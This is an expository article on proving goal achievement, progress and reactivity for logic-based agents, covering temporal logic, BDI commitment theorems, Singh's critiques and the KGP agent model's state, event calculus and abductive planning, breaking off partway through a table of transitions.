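# Proving that logic-based agents achieve their goals, make progress and respond to events

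## What a logic-based agent is and what can be proved about one

A logic-based agent is a program whose designers specify its beliefs, goals and choice of action in a formal logic. It acts with some autonomy in an environment, often on behalf of a user. For example, it may steer a robot, bid in an online market or put aircraft in order for landing. Since the specification consists of formulas, one can try to prove what follows from it. Most of the interesting claims are about how the agent behaves over time. In *A Formal Analysis of KGP Agents* (2006), Sadri and Toni used the word "welfare" for three of them: that the agent achieves its goals, makes progress, and is aware of its own reactions to changes around it. Their results are about one agent model, KGP (Knowledge, Goals and Plan).

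### Observing, deciding and acting

Agents of this kind run in a loop, which Kowalski and Sadri (1996) wrote as a procedure with a clock in *Towards a unified agent architecture that combines rationality with reactivity*. At time T, the agent observes and records any input. It may check the input against its rules. It then spends R units of time building a plan to achieve its goals. It executes one action of the plan at T + R + 1 and starts the next round at T + R + 2.

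The problem is R, which has no bound in a planner that must complete its plan before acting. The world may have changed by the time such a planner acts. A purely reactive agent matches inputs against rules such as "if there is an obstacle ahead, turn right". It finishes within a small fixed time but need not have any explicit goal. Kowalski and Sadri addressed this with a reasoning procedure that pauses after n inference steps, so that the agent can act and observe, and then resumes where it stopped.

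The agent has to carry a state from one round to the next. The usual way to describe this state is the belief-desire-intention model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planning creatures. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) distinguishes between Bratman's philosophy, the logic that Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built on it, and the many programming frameworks that use beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures.

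Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argued for three components, beliefs, desires and intentions, using the example of an air traffic system that sequences landings. The system needs beliefs because no single sensor reading covers the whole wind field, and desires to record which landing times it should meet. It needs intentions because the wind can shift while it is still computing a sequence or while the aircraft are already flying it. Recomputing everything at each shift uses up time, and sticking to an old sequence regardless means missing the target landing times. Storing the current choice as an intention lets the system keep to it and reconsider only when something significant has changed. In a KGP agent, knowledge, goals and plan fill these three roles.

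### Three questions about a delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries a parcel to an office and must also answer calls from staff on the way. We can ask whether it delivers the parcel, whether it gets closer to delivering it, and whether it answers each call and knows that it has answered.

Temporal logic gives these questions an exact form. Its formulas describe a run of the agent, that is, the sequence of states it passes through. Three operators do most of the work:

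- □p, "always p": p holds now and at every later moment.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later moment.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment before that.

A further operator, B, marks belief: B p means that the agent believes p. Let d count the corridors the robot still has to cross, plus one for the hand-over, so that d = 0 exactly when the parcel is delivered. The questions then become:

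- Delivery: ◇ delivered
- Progress: for every n > 0, □(d = n → ◇ d < n)
- Answering and knowing it: for every call c, □(call(c) → ◇(answer(c) ∧ ◇ B answered(c)))

These formulas only illustrate the three notions, which Sadri and Toni define for the KGP model. The progress formula implies the delivery formula because d is a whole number and cannot keep falling forever without reaching 0. If d were a distance in metres, the implication would fail, since a robot could cover half the remaining distance in each round and never arrive. A stricter requirement would be that d never rises. A run in which a locked door forces a longer route violates this requirement even if the parcel arrives.

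The formula about calls has two parts, and a system can satisfy one without the other. An answering machine with no memory satisfies □(call(c) → ◇ answer(c)), but it has no belief about what it did.

### Safety, liveness and fairness

Computer scientists sort such formulas by the way they can fail. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens in any run, and a liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens in every run. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact by treating a property P as a set of infinite runs:

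- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

"The robot never drops the parcel" is a safety property, because a drop happens at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards undoes it. "The robot eventually delivers" is a liveness property, because delivery is still possible after any delay. The requirement that an answer follows every call is also liveness, and Alpern and Schneider's examples include its general form, that every request for service is eventually met. A formula with "until" combines safety and liveness. For example, carrying U at_door means that the robot does not let go of the parcel before it reaches the door (safety) and that it does reach the door (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved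 that every property can be split in this way into a safety part and a liveness part.

The distinction is useful because the two kinds of property need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity, such as d, that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

Adding a deadline to a liveness goal makes it a safety property. For example, "delivered within 50 steps" is a safety property because after 50 steps without a delivery, no continuation of the run can satisfy it. Goals in the KGP model can have time limits, so achieving a goal there can be a safety property.

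Liveness claims usually need an assumption about how the agent divides its time. Suppose that in each round the robot either drives one corridor or answers one call, and that calls never stop coming. The robot could answer calls forever and never drive, even though driving is possible in every round, and ◇ delivered would then be false. Fairness excludes such runs by assuming that a step that is always possible from some point on is taken infinitely often (◇□ possible(s) → □◇ taken(s)). A designer can assume fairness or build it in, for example by making the robot alternate between driving and answering. Fairness alone does not guarantee that deadlines are met, since a fair run may put off driving for a million rounds.

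### What is true and what the agent believes

The formula ◇ delivered means that the parcel is eventually delivered, while ◇ B delivered means that the robot's database eventually records it as delivered. Neither implies the other. If the robot misreads a door number and leaves the parcel at the wrong office, it wrongly believes it has delivered the parcel. If a colleague takes the parcel from the tray to the right desk while the robot's camera points elsewhere, the parcel is delivered but the robot keeps looking for the door.

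Many proofs about agents establish only whether an agent believes it has achieved its goals, not whether it has. In *On Modelling Multi-agent Systems Declaratively*, Bracciali, Mancarella and colleagues (2005) define a "successful" agent as one whose desires all appear in its mental state, and they note that such an agent may be wrong in believing that it has succeeded in the world. Kowalski (2015), in slides for a talk, conflated believed and actual success when he described an agent's task as making its goals true "in the world as seen through its beliefs".

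There is still a good argument for proving things about an agent's beliefs. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) argue that nobody can model the physical world completely, so a guarantee about the world rests on modelling assumptions that users may never see. They prefer to verify the agent's decisions for every combination of inputs it could receive. Instead of □¬bad, they prove □B¬bad, which means the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Instead of ◇good, they prove ◇B good, which means the agent eventually believes that something good is happening.

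They explain □B¬bad as meaning that the agent never believes something bad happens. Strictly, that is □¬B bad. The formula they wrote is stronger, because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad happens. If "bad" means that a robot's path is blocked, a robot with no belief either way satisfies □¬B bad but not □B¬bad.

Inferring fact from belief requires a premise that connects them. If □(B delivered → delivered) holds, meaning that the robot never wrongly believes a delivery has happened, then ◇ B delivered implies ◇ delivered. This premise is about door numbers, sensors and the building, so analysis of the agent's program alone cannot establish it. Engineers have to support it by testing or with a separate model of the hardware. Inferring belief from fact requires a different premise, □(delivered → ◇ B delivered), meaning that the robot eventually finds out about every delivery.

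### Logic programs, integrity constraints and abduction

KGP agents, and several of their relatives, do their reasoning with logic programs. A logic program is a set of rules of the form H ← L₁, …, Lₙ, which means that H holds if all of L₁ to Lₙ hold. A rule with no conditions is a fact. A condition may also have the form "not p", which succeeds when the program fails to derive p; logic programmers call this negation as failure. Three lines are enough for a crude version of the robot:

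```
delivered ← at_door, release
at_door   ← drive
call      ⇒ answer
```

The lines with ← are rules. The line with ⇒ is an integrity constraint, a condition that the agent must keep satisfied. No rule has drive, release or answer as its conclusion, so the program cannot derive them. They are abducibles, which are things the agent may assume. Because these abducibles are the agent's own actions, assuming one means planning to do it.

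Abduction is the search for assumptions that make a query true without breaking the constraints. *Abductive logic programming* (1992) surveyed the early work on it. Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, in *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2008), give the definition that KGP uses. Leaving out its treatment of time, it runs as follows. Let P be the rules and I the constraints. A set Δ of abducibles answers a query Q if

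- P together with Δ entails Q, and
- for each constraint "body ⇒ head" in I, if P together with Δ entails the body, it also entails the head.

Suppose the robot is given the query "delivered". Working backwards, it finds that delivered requires at_door and release, and that at_door requires drive, so Δ = {drive, release}. Nobody has called, so the constraint requires no further action, and Δ is a plan. If someone then calls, the robot records the fact "call". The old Δ is no longer a plan, because the program entails call but not answer. Adding the missing action gives {drive, release, answer}. If the robot had no parcel to deliver, the query would be empty, but the constraint would still require Δ = {answer}. The same mechanism thus produces both plans and reactions, which is why Kowalski and Sadri could treat the condition-action rules of reactive agents as integrity constraints.

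Under the definition, the constraint "call ⇒ answer" only rules out any Δ that leaves the call unanswered. It can't be used to infer from the absence of an answer that nobody called, as an ordinary implication could be in classical logic.

The toy program cannot handle actions that are possible separately but not at the same time. If the robot cannot talk while it drives, we add the constraint "drive, answer ⇒ false". Once a call has come in, no Δ yields delivered, even though the robot could drive first and answer afterwards, or the other way round. The program cannot express this because it has no notion of time. In KGP, every action and every changeable property has a time, and an abductive answer is a pair consisting of a set of assumptions and a set of constraints on their times. The robot can then drive at one time and answer at another.

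Abduction produces a derivation within the agent's own program. The rule at_door ← drive is false in any building with a locked door, so a plan that relies on it will fail there even if the derivation is correct.

### Why the SOCS project wanted provable agents

Logics of belief and intention existed well before KGP, and so did working agents, but the proofs were not about the programs that ran. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged that their own idealised design assumed an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, and that it relied on provability procedures that are not computable. The systems they deployed used a simpler representation, with explicit beliefs limited to plain facts about the current state of the world.

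SOCS (societies of computees) was a European research project on agents built in computational logic, which it called "computees". The partners were Imperial College London, City University London and the universities of Pisa, Bologna, Ferrara and Cyprus. SOCS's *Project General Objective* describes two unsatisfactory options: low-level implementations with no logical characterisation, which nobody can verify, and abstract specifications that are often computationally intractable. The project aimed to produce models that one could both reason about formally and run, with a proof that the running version matches the model.

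SOCS emphasised proof because its intended applications were air traffic management and electronic commerce, where agents with different owners come and go and may hold false beliefs about one another. Simulation can cover only some of the possible runs of such an open system. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the work had three phases of about a year each, and the third was to identify desirable properties and prove under what circumstances they hold. The properties that SOCS first listed were largely social, such as selfishness, altruism and compliance with protocols. The welfare of the individual agent became prominent later. Sadri and Toni's 2006 paper cites a 2005 SOCS technical report titled *Computees and welfare*.

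### Three kinds of proof

Sadri and Toni take the KGP model's definitions of states and steps as axioms and derive a theorem about every agent that fits them, whatever its goals. Because the theorem is this general, its proof cannot rely on anything peculiar to one agent, such as the robot's corridors being short.

Deduction in a logic of programs proves that one particular agent program satisfies a formula such as ◇ B delivered. The proof proceeds step by step from axioms that describe what each instruction does to the agent's beliefs and goals. A person or a theorem prover has to find the invariant or decreasing quantity that the proof needs.

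Exhaustive search, known as model checking, does not need that step. A tool generates every possible run of a model of the agent, or of the program itself, and tests the formula on each. The number of different states must be finite, and the result holds only for the agent and the range of inputs that the tool explored. When the formula fails, the tool can return a run that breaks it. For the robot, this might be a particular order of calls and corridors after which one caller never gets an answer.

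## From commitment to achievement in logics of intention

The first proofs that an agent achieves its goals start from commitment. If an agent never drops a goal until it has achieved it, then any goal it eventually drops must have been achieved. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, formalized this argument as a theorem. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, then proved versions of it for agents with three different degrees of commitment. In both theories, most of the difficulty concerns whether the agent ever drops the goal.

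### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque describe an agent's mind with two sets of courses of events. The agent believes p (B p) when p is true in every course it considers possible. It has the goal p (G p) when p is true in every course it has chosen. The chosen courses must be among those it considers possible, so it cannot aim at something it believes will never happen.

Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates their definitions. Leaving out the agent's name, they use two abbreviations:

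- LATER p means ¬p ∧ ◇p: p is false now and will be true at some point.
- BEFORE(p, q) means that if q ever comes true, p has come true by then.

A persistent goal is then

P-GOAL p = G LATER p ∧ B ¬p ∧ BEFORE(B p ∨ B □¬p, ¬G LATER p)

A delivery robot with the persistent goal "delivered" has chosen a future in which the parcel arrives, and it believes that the parcel has not arrived yet. It will not drop the goal until it believes that the parcel has arrived or never will. Cohen and Levesque themselves thought this fanatical. According to Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, they therefore added a relativised version, which the agent may also drop when a further condition q, such as "the sender still wants the parcel delivered", becomes false.

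### The theorem of Cohen and Levesque

Their theorem, "From persistence to eventualities", has three premises and the conclusion ◇p:

- Persistence: P-GOAL p.
- Competence: □(B p → p). Whenever the agent believes p, p is true.
- Dropping without despair: ¬BEFORE(B □¬p, ¬G LATER p). At some moment the agent drops the goal, and up to then it has not come to believe that p will never hold.

For the robot, the proof runs as follows.

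1. At some moment t the robot drops the goal, and up to t it has never believed the parcel undeliverable (dropping without despair).
2. At t or earlier, the robot believed either that the parcel was delivered or that it never would be (persistence).
3. By step 1 it did not believe the latter, so at some moment it believed that the parcel was delivered.
4. At that moment the parcel was delivered (competence).

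Competence here means only accuracy about p, not skill at bringing p about. A robot that can't move is competent about delivery if it never wrongly believes that a parcel has arrived.

Cohen and Levesque also assume "no infinite persistence", ◇¬G LATER p, for every agent and every p. Agents therefore eventually drop all goals of this kind, so we no longer have to show separately that the robot drops its goal. It is enough to show that the robot never comes to believe the parcel undeliverable.

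### Three commitment strategies

Rao and Georgeff replaced the single future with a tree that branches where the agent can choose between actions and where an action can succeed or fail. "Inevitable p" means p is true on every path from the present moment, and "optional p" means it is true on at least one. They also made intention a basic notion alongside belief and goal, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined it as a special kind of persistent goal. This let them vary the rule for dropping an intention without changing what an intention is.

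They use a weak form of "until", written W here to keep it apart from U. The formula p W q is true if p holds up to a moment when q holds, and also if p holds forever and q never comes. Let J stand for INTEND(inevitable ◇ delivered), the robot's intention that the parcel arrive whatever happens. The three strategies are:

- Blind: J → inevitable (J W B delivered)
- Single-minded: J → inevitable (J W (B delivered ∨ ¬B optional ◇ delivered))
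- Open-minded: J → inevitable (J W (B delivered ∨ ¬GOAL optional ◇ delivered))

A blindly committed robot keeps the intention until it believes it has delivered the parcel. A single-minded robot may also drop the intention when it no longer believes delivery is possible, and an open-minded robot may also drop it when delivery is no longer one of its goals. Rao and Georgeff match Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true. The match is loose, because the single-minded formula lets a robot give up when it no longer has an opinion on whether delivery is possible, while Cohen and Levesque's definition makes it continue until it believes delivery is impossible.

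Blind commitment restricts the robot's beliefs as well as its intentions. In Rao and Georgeff's system, an agent that intends something to be inevitable also has the goal that it be possible and believes that it is possible. So as long as a blindly committed robot does not believe the parcel has been delivered, it must keep believing that it can deliver it, even in front of a bricked-up corridor.

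### Deriving achievement

The derivation for the blindly committed robot uses two more axioms. "No infinite deferral" is INTEND(p) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(p), which means that on every path the agent eventually drops the intention. "True beliefs" is B p → p.

1. The robot has the intention: J.
2. Blind commitment gives inevitable (J W B delivered).
3. By the definition of W, each path is of one of two kinds. Either the robot at some moment believes the parcel delivered, or it holds J forever.
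4. No infinite deferral gives inevitable ◇¬J, so there is no path on which it holds J forever.
5. Hence inevitable ◇ B delivered: on every path the robot comes to believe that it has succeeded.
6. True beliefs, applied at that later moment, gives inevitable ◇ delivered.

Steps 1 to 5 are Rao and Georgeff's first theorem, and step 6 is their second. Rao and Georgeff concede that real agents can hardly satisfy a general axiom that all their beliefs are true, because it covers beliefs about the future. Step 6 requires only that the parcel has been delivered when the robot believes it has.

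The axiom of no infinite deferral, by which an agent eventually gives up every intention, also needs a restriction. In Rao and Georgeff's system an agent intends every logical truth, so the robot always intends that the parcel be delivered or not delivered, which contradicts the axiom. Rao and Georgeff suggest limiting the axiom to intentions to act, but their reason is to allow for goals of keeping something true. The proof above needs the axiom for J, so one would have to limit it less severely.

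With the weaker strategies, step 3 leaves a further possibility, that the robot gives up. Excluding it takes one more premise:

- For the single-minded robot: inevitable ((B optional ◇ delivered) W B delivered). On every path it goes on believing delivery possible until it believes the parcel delivered.
- For the open-minded robot: inevitable ((GOAL optional ◇ delivered) W B delivered). On every path it keeps possible delivery as a goal until then.

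The single-minded robot's commitment formula and no infinite deferral together imply that at some moment it either believes the parcel delivered or no longer believes delivery possible. Under the added premise, it can lose the belief that delivery is possible only after coming to believe the parcel delivered, so in both cases it reaches B delivered. The argument for the open-minded robot is the same with GOAL in place of B.

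### Robots that never act and robots that are wrong

We can test the premises on four runs of a single-minded robot.

| What happens | It drops the intention | It thinks delivery possible until it believes it done | It never wrongly believes the parcel delivered | Parcel delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in its dock forever and remains hopeful | no | yes | yes | no |
| It stays in its dock, and sees a colleague deliver the parcel | yes | yes | yes | yes |
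| It leaves the parcel at the wrong office and believes it has succeeded | yes | yes | no | no |
| It decides that the corridor is closed for good | yes | no | yes | no |

The robot at the wrong office fails only at step 6. Its commitment has also ended. If it discovers the mistake the next day, the three formulas don't require it to adopt the intention again.

The two robots in the dock are a bigger problem for the theory. The "no infinite deferral" axiom forbids keeping an intention forever but, despite its name, does not forbid procrastination. It therefore excludes the hopeful robot, which never gives up its intention, but does not require any robot to move. The robot that watches a colleague do the work satisfies every premise.

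Rao and Georgeff's system includes the axiom INTEND(does(e)) → does(e), under which an agent attempts any single basic action e that it intends. They point out that their first two theorems don't use this axiom, so the theorems hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They add that the weaker strategies need extra premises that an agent cannot enforce, because those premises depend on what happens in the world.

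They try to do better with their third theorem, which concerns a single-minded agent that at every moment intends some basic action and "preserves" its beliefs over that action, meaning that if it believed beforehand that delivery would still be possible after the action, it believes so afterwards too. From this they derive the premise that the agent keeps believing delivery is possible, then apply the first theorem. If the agent's beliefs are also true, it delivers.

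This proof has a gap. The formula for preserved beliefs requires the belief to survive on only one of the paths that follow the action, but the conclusion is about every path. An attempt can fail, and on the path where it fails the robot may lose the belief and drop the intention. The belief therefore has to survive both success and failure. Rao and Georgeff introduce the condition for "a world free of surprises", where this is reasonable to assume, but a delivery robot in a busy building does not operate in such a world.

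Even with that repair, the intended actions need not relate to the parcel. A robot meets the conditions if at each moment it intends to turn on the spot and believes that delivery is still possible. The assumption of no infinite deferral then guarantees that the robot will come to believe the parcel has been delivered, although someone else must have delivered it.

### Singh's criticism

Munindar Singh made the objection about inaction against Cohen and Levesque in a 1992 paper, which Creel quotes at length. His example is the proposition that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Singh can have this as a persistent goal, never come to believe that it will not happen, and never be mistaken about whether it has happened. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither man tries and Kohl does not know of the goal. Singh attributed the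 problem to the assumption of no infinite persistence, which does not exclude procrastination. He also noted that the theory lacks a fairness assumption, which would guarantee that an agent that keeps attempting an action eventually succeeds.

The theorem does not make Kohl climb Everest. If he never does, an accurate Singh never believes that he has. No infinite persistence rules out keeping the goal forever, so Singh must eventually drop it, and persistence allows this only once he believes that the ascent will never happen. The three attitudes Singh thought he could "easily" combine are therefore incompatible in any world where Kohl never climbs Everest. Singh is right that this is a poor account of how agents achieve things, because whether an agent satisfies the premises depends on what Kohl does rather than on anything the agent does.

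In response, Creel's thesis removes the assumption of no infinite persistence. The theorem still holds, since its premise about dropping the goal already implies that the agent drops it at some point. But the change deals with the Kohl example, because Singh can now keep the goal forever, in which case that premise is false and the theorem does not apply to him.

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an article with the same title as the thesis, went further with a different assumption. They assumed that if an agent has a persistent goal p and drops it without having believed p impossible, then at some point it has a "strong" intention to achieve p. The agent is then committed to bringing p about by its own action and believes it is about to carry out a particular sequence of actions that will do so. If that belief is correct, p follows. This assumption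 connects achievement with action, but no fact about the agent's abilities supports it. It also seems too strong for the robot whose colleague delivers the parcel first, because that robot would still have to believe, at some time, that it was about to deliver the parcel itself.

Two more of Singh's objections concern Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending an action. An agent intends action a if it has the persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is not yet true. So an agent that has just knocked on a door cannot intend to knock again, because it believes it has already knocked. Creel and colleagues reply that one intends an action together with an outcome. A lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each stroke, so each intention has a different object.

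The remaining objection concerns a cafeteria worker who has one order for tea and one for coffee, and picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour. Under the definition, the worker fulfils the intention to serve coffee only if they believed, before the first step, that they were about to take a cup, pour coffee and carry it to the table. The worker did not believe this, so the intention is unfulfilled even if the coffee reaches the table. Creel and colleagues introduce a weak intention for such cases, in which an agent commits to achieving something through its own actions without yet having a full plan. A delivery robot with two parcels needs the same allowance if both routes begin in the same corridor.

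Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, had already argued that persistence is the wrong account of commitment. For example, Joe intends to go to Mars, then realises that he does not want to suffer through the training. He ought to be able to drop the intention even though he has not achieved it and does not believe it impossible. Relativising the intention to his reason for going does not help, because that reason, a place in the history books, is still valid. Letting agents drop intentions that have become too burdensome reduces the rule to "intend something as long as it is useful", and an agent that has to work out what is useful at every moment gains nothing from having intentions.

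Singh proposed a degree of commitment instead, equal to the utility the agent expects from the intention. The agent reconsiders only when it has spent much more effort than this, or has run out of methods that are safe enough and take little enough effort. This is closer to how a robot with a limited battery should behave. But the simple argument from commitment to success no longer holds, since the robot may abandon a delivery that one more attempt would have completed.

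### From modal logic to running programs

Neither theory gives programmers a method for building an agent that satisfies it. Their definition of belief idealises agents as believing every consequence of their beliefs. Creel notes that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designers, not as a logic for agents to reason with.

One also cannot find a persistent goal by inspecting a program's memory. The last clause of the definition is about when the agent will drop the goal, so, as Khan observes, one does not know whether an agent has a persistent goal until the agent drops it. An agent may even be wrong about its own commitments, because it need not represent this clause. To show that a program has persistent goals, one would have to prove something about all of its possible runs.

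Creel mentions one working system, the Procedural Reasoning System, an architecture built on beliefs, desires and intentions that was first used to detect faults on the space shuttle. But Khan found a lasting gap between the theories and the programming languages, and attributed it mainly to the languages' lack of declarative goals. A declarative goal describes the state the agent wants, such as "the parcel is at the office". Most languages had only goals to do something, which amounted to procedures such as "drive down the corridor, then release the parcel".

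This matters for the theorems because every commitment strategy depends on a test for B delivered. A robot that has only the procedure can tell when it has reached the last line, but it has no formula to compare with its beliefs. It therefore cannot notice that a colleague has moved the parcel in the meantime, or that the procedure has ended with the parcel still in its tray. It also cannot try another route when the procedure fails, because it has no record of what the procedure was for.

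Some later work started from the theories. Creel wrote a prototype agent in a rule-based language to test the revised theory of intention. Khan's *Rational Agents* (2018) defined SR-APL, a programming language in which an agent's declarative goals and adopted plans must be consistent with each other and with what the agent knows. Khan proved that agents written in SR-APL meet some requirements of rationality, though the language models an idealised agent. Other researchers started from existing agent languages and proved properties of the programs themselves. KGP, another attempt to close the gap, specified agents as logic programs.

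## How a KGP agent is specified and how it runs

A KGP agent stores each goal as a formula with a time. Anyone who inspects the agent's state can see what it aims to achieve, by when, and through which actions. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals don't allow this. Kakas and colleagues (2008) specify the agent in four layers: a state that holds its records, goals and plans; reasoning capabilities that draw conclusions from the state; eight transitions that change the state; and a cycle theory that picks the next transition.

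### The state

The state has four components, ⟨KB₀, F, C, Σ⟩:

- KB₀ is the agent's record of the past. It contains facts of the form executed(a, t), meaning that the agent did a at time t, and observed(ℓ, t), meaning that it observed ℓ at t, where ℓ is a fluent or the negation of one. A third form, observed(c, a[t′], t), means that it noticed at t that agent c had done a at t′.
- F is a forest, a set of trees made of goals and actions. The root of each tree is a top-level goal, and the leaves form the current plan for it.
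- C is a set of constraints on the times of goals and actions.
- Σ records the actual times of actions the agent has carried out.

Kakas and colleagues illustrate this with an agent, c1, that must fix a problem, p2, and needs two resources, r1 and r2, to do so. They suggest thinking of p2 as arranging a transfer to the airport, r1 as a taxi and r2 as a train ticket. The agent has decided to ask a taxi company, c2, for the taxi.

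```
p2 fixed                       time τ1
├── have r1                    time τ2
│   └── ask c2 for r1          time τ4
└── have r2                    time τ3

C:  10 < τ1 ≤ 20,  τ2 < τ1,  τ3 < τ1,  τ4 < τ2
```

Every node has its own time variable, which also serves as its name, so an agent can want a taxi on two occasions without confusing the two goals. The constraints require p2 to be solved after time 10 and no later than 20, and both resources to be obtained before p2 is solved. The taxi and the ticket can come in either order.

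Suppose the agent sends its request at 7 and notices at 9 that it has the ticket. Both events are recorded in KB₀, and τ4 = 7 is added to Σ. Nothing is added to Σ for the ticket, because action execution is the only transition that writes to Σ. None of the formal transitions gives times to goals, although the paper's informal outline describes goals as receiving them too.

The agent can plan only for what the paper calls mental fluents. It can only observe the others, called sensing fluents, such as whether a network connection is on. Actions are physical, communicative or sensing. Top-level goals are either reactive, which the agent adopts in response to events, or non-reactive, which it chooses by its preferences.

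### What holds at a given time

The agent works out what is true at a time with the event calculus, a logic program about actions and their effects that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. These are the rules for a positive fluent F:

```
holds_at(F, T) ← happens(A, S), initiates(A, S, F),
                 S < T, not clipped(S, F, T)
holds_at(F, T) ← initially(F), not clipped(0, F, T), 0 ≤ T
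holds_at(F, T) ← observed(F, S), S ≤ T, not clipped(S, F, T)

clipped(S, F, T) ← happens(A, R), terminates(A, R, F), S ≤ R < T
clipped(S, F, T) ← observed(¬F, R), S ≤ R < T

happens(A, T) ← executed(A, T)
happens(A, T) ← observed(C, A[T], T′)
```

A fluent holds if an action initiated it, if it held at the beginning, or if the agent observed it, provided that nothing has ended it since. The rules write this last condition as "not clipped", where "not" is negation as failure, so fluents persist by default. In the matching rules for ¬F, "terminates" replaces "initiates" and "declipped" replaces "clipped". For each domain, the designer specifies what each action initiates and terminates, what holds initially, and the preconditions of each action.

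The agent checks its goals using its temporal reasoning capability, which derives conclusions from this program. The agent believes that ℓ holds at t if it can derive holds_at(ℓ, t).

The agent can derive a contradiction at the moment it observes something that conflicts with what it believed. Suppose it starts without a ticket and observes at 9 that it has one. The observation makes "have r2" true from 9 onwards, but it ends "not have r2" only after 9, because the rule for declipped has the condition R < T. At 9, the agent can therefore derive both. Kakas and colleagues added the observation rules for clipped and declipped to prevent such conflicts, and these rules do so at every later time. Replacing R < T with R ≤ T in those two rules also removes the conflict at 9.

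### Planning by abduction

To plan, the agent adds two abducibles to the event calculus. It may assume that an action happens at some time, assume_happens(A, T), or that a fluent holds at some time, assume_holds(F, T). Three integrity constraints restrict these assumptions:

```
holds_at(F, T), holds_at(¬F, T) ⇒ false
assume_happens(A, T), precondition(A, P) ⇒ holds_at(P, T)
assume_happens(A, T), not executed(A, T), time_now(N) ⇒ T > N
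```

A fluent and its negation cannot hold at the same time, the preconditions of every planned action must hold, and every action not yet carried out must be scheduled for a future time.

Planning for a goal ℓ[τ] means finding an abductive answer to the query holds_at(ℓ, τ). The agent assumes that everything else in the forest will happen or hold, and it respects the times in C and Σ. Each action assumed in the answer becomes a new action in the tree, and each assumed fluent becomes a subgoal. If the designer has written that asking c2 initiates having the taxi, then the query for "have r1" has the answer "ask c2 at τ4", with the constraints τ4 < τ2 and τ4 > now. The agent can start acting before its plan is complete, because subgoals can stand in for the parts it has not worked out.

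This definition is too permissive for proofs in two ways. First, an abductive answer must meet its conditions for every choice of times that satisfies the constraints. If the constraints contradict one another, no such choice exists and the answer qualifies trivially. *A logic-based approach to model computees* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2003) set out an earlier version of the model, which required that some choice of times satisfy the constraints. A proof about the 2008 model needs the same requirement.

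Second, whenever the agent assumes assume_holds(ℓ, τ), it can derive holds_at(ℓ, τ). So unless another constraint forbids it, the agent may "plan" to fix p2 by adopting the subgoal of fixing p2, and then do the same again. A theorem that KGP agents achieve their goals must exclude such plans, for example by assuming that every chain of subgoals ends in actions.

The conflict at time 9 breaks the first integrity constraint whatever the agent assumes about the future, and it persists because KB₀ keeps every record. Without the change from < to ≤, an agent could never again find a plan with satisfiable constraints after one such conflict.

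### Choosing goals and reacting

Goal decision chooses the non-reactive top-level goals. It uses a logic program with priorities, which consists of named rules and further rules that rank them. For the delivery robot, with N as the current time, a designer might write:

```
d:  delivered at τ, τ < N + 30  ←  carrying a parcel at N
e:  outside at τ,   τ < N + 5   ←  fire alarm at N
    e ≻ d                       ←  fire alarm at N
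```

The designer also declares the two goals incompatible. When the alarm rings, both rules apply but e outranks d, so the robot adopts only the goal of being outside.

A goal is "credulously" preferred if a consistent set of rules supports it and no conflicting set outranks that set. It is "sceptically" preferred if, in addition, no incompatible goal is credulously preferred. Goal decision returns a maximal set of sceptically preferred goals. If no rule applies, the set is empty. If two incompatible goals have equally good support, goal decision fails.

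Reactivity creates the other top-level goals. It runs the planning program with an empty query and with reactive rules as extra integrity constraints.

The remaining capabilities are simpler. One looks up an action's preconditions, another looks up its effects, and constraint solving checks whether a set of time constraints has a solution together with C and Σ.

### When a goal counts as achieved or timed out

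Most proofs about KGP agents rely on two definitions, both of which use valuations. A valuation σ assigns a time to every time variable. Let S be the state and *now* be the current time.

- achieved(S, ℓ[τ], now): there is a valuation σ that satisfies C, Σ and τ ≤ now, and the agent can derive that ℓ holds at the time σ gives to τ.
- timed_out(S, x[τ], now): there is no valuation that satisfies C, Σ and τ > now. Here x can be a fluent literal or an action.

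Whether a goal counts as achieved therefore depends on what the agent can derive from its own records. A goal can count as achieved because it held earlier, even if it no longer holds. If the agent believes that it fixed p2 at 12 and that the problem came back at 14, the goal still counts as achieved at 15. If the agent fixed p2 at 8 and it stays fixed, the goal counts as achieved only from 11 on, because τ1 must be later than 10.

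A goal can be both achieved and timed out at the same time. At time 20, no permitted value of τ1 lies in the future, so the goal of fixing p2 has timed out. If the agent fixes p2 at exactly time 20, the goal is also achieved. A proof that treats the two cases as mutually exclusive would be wrong at the deadline.

The definition also prevents the agent from using the last permitted moment for an action in a plan. With whole-number times, the constraints on p2 allow the agent to request the taxi at 18, have it at 19 and finish at 20. But at 18 the request has no permitted time later than the present, so it has timed out and the agent will not select it. The latest the agent can send the request is 17.

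### The eight transitions

| Transition | What it reads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal introduction (GI) | The goals that goal decision returns | Replaces the forest and the time constraints |
| Reactivity (RE) | KB₀, the non-reactive trees and the reactive rules | Replaces the reactive trees and adds time constraints |
| Plan introduction (PI) | One leaf goal | Adds a plan for it and time constraints |
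| Sensing introduction (SI) | Preconditions of planned actions that the agent does not know to be true | Adds earlier sensing actions to the same trees |
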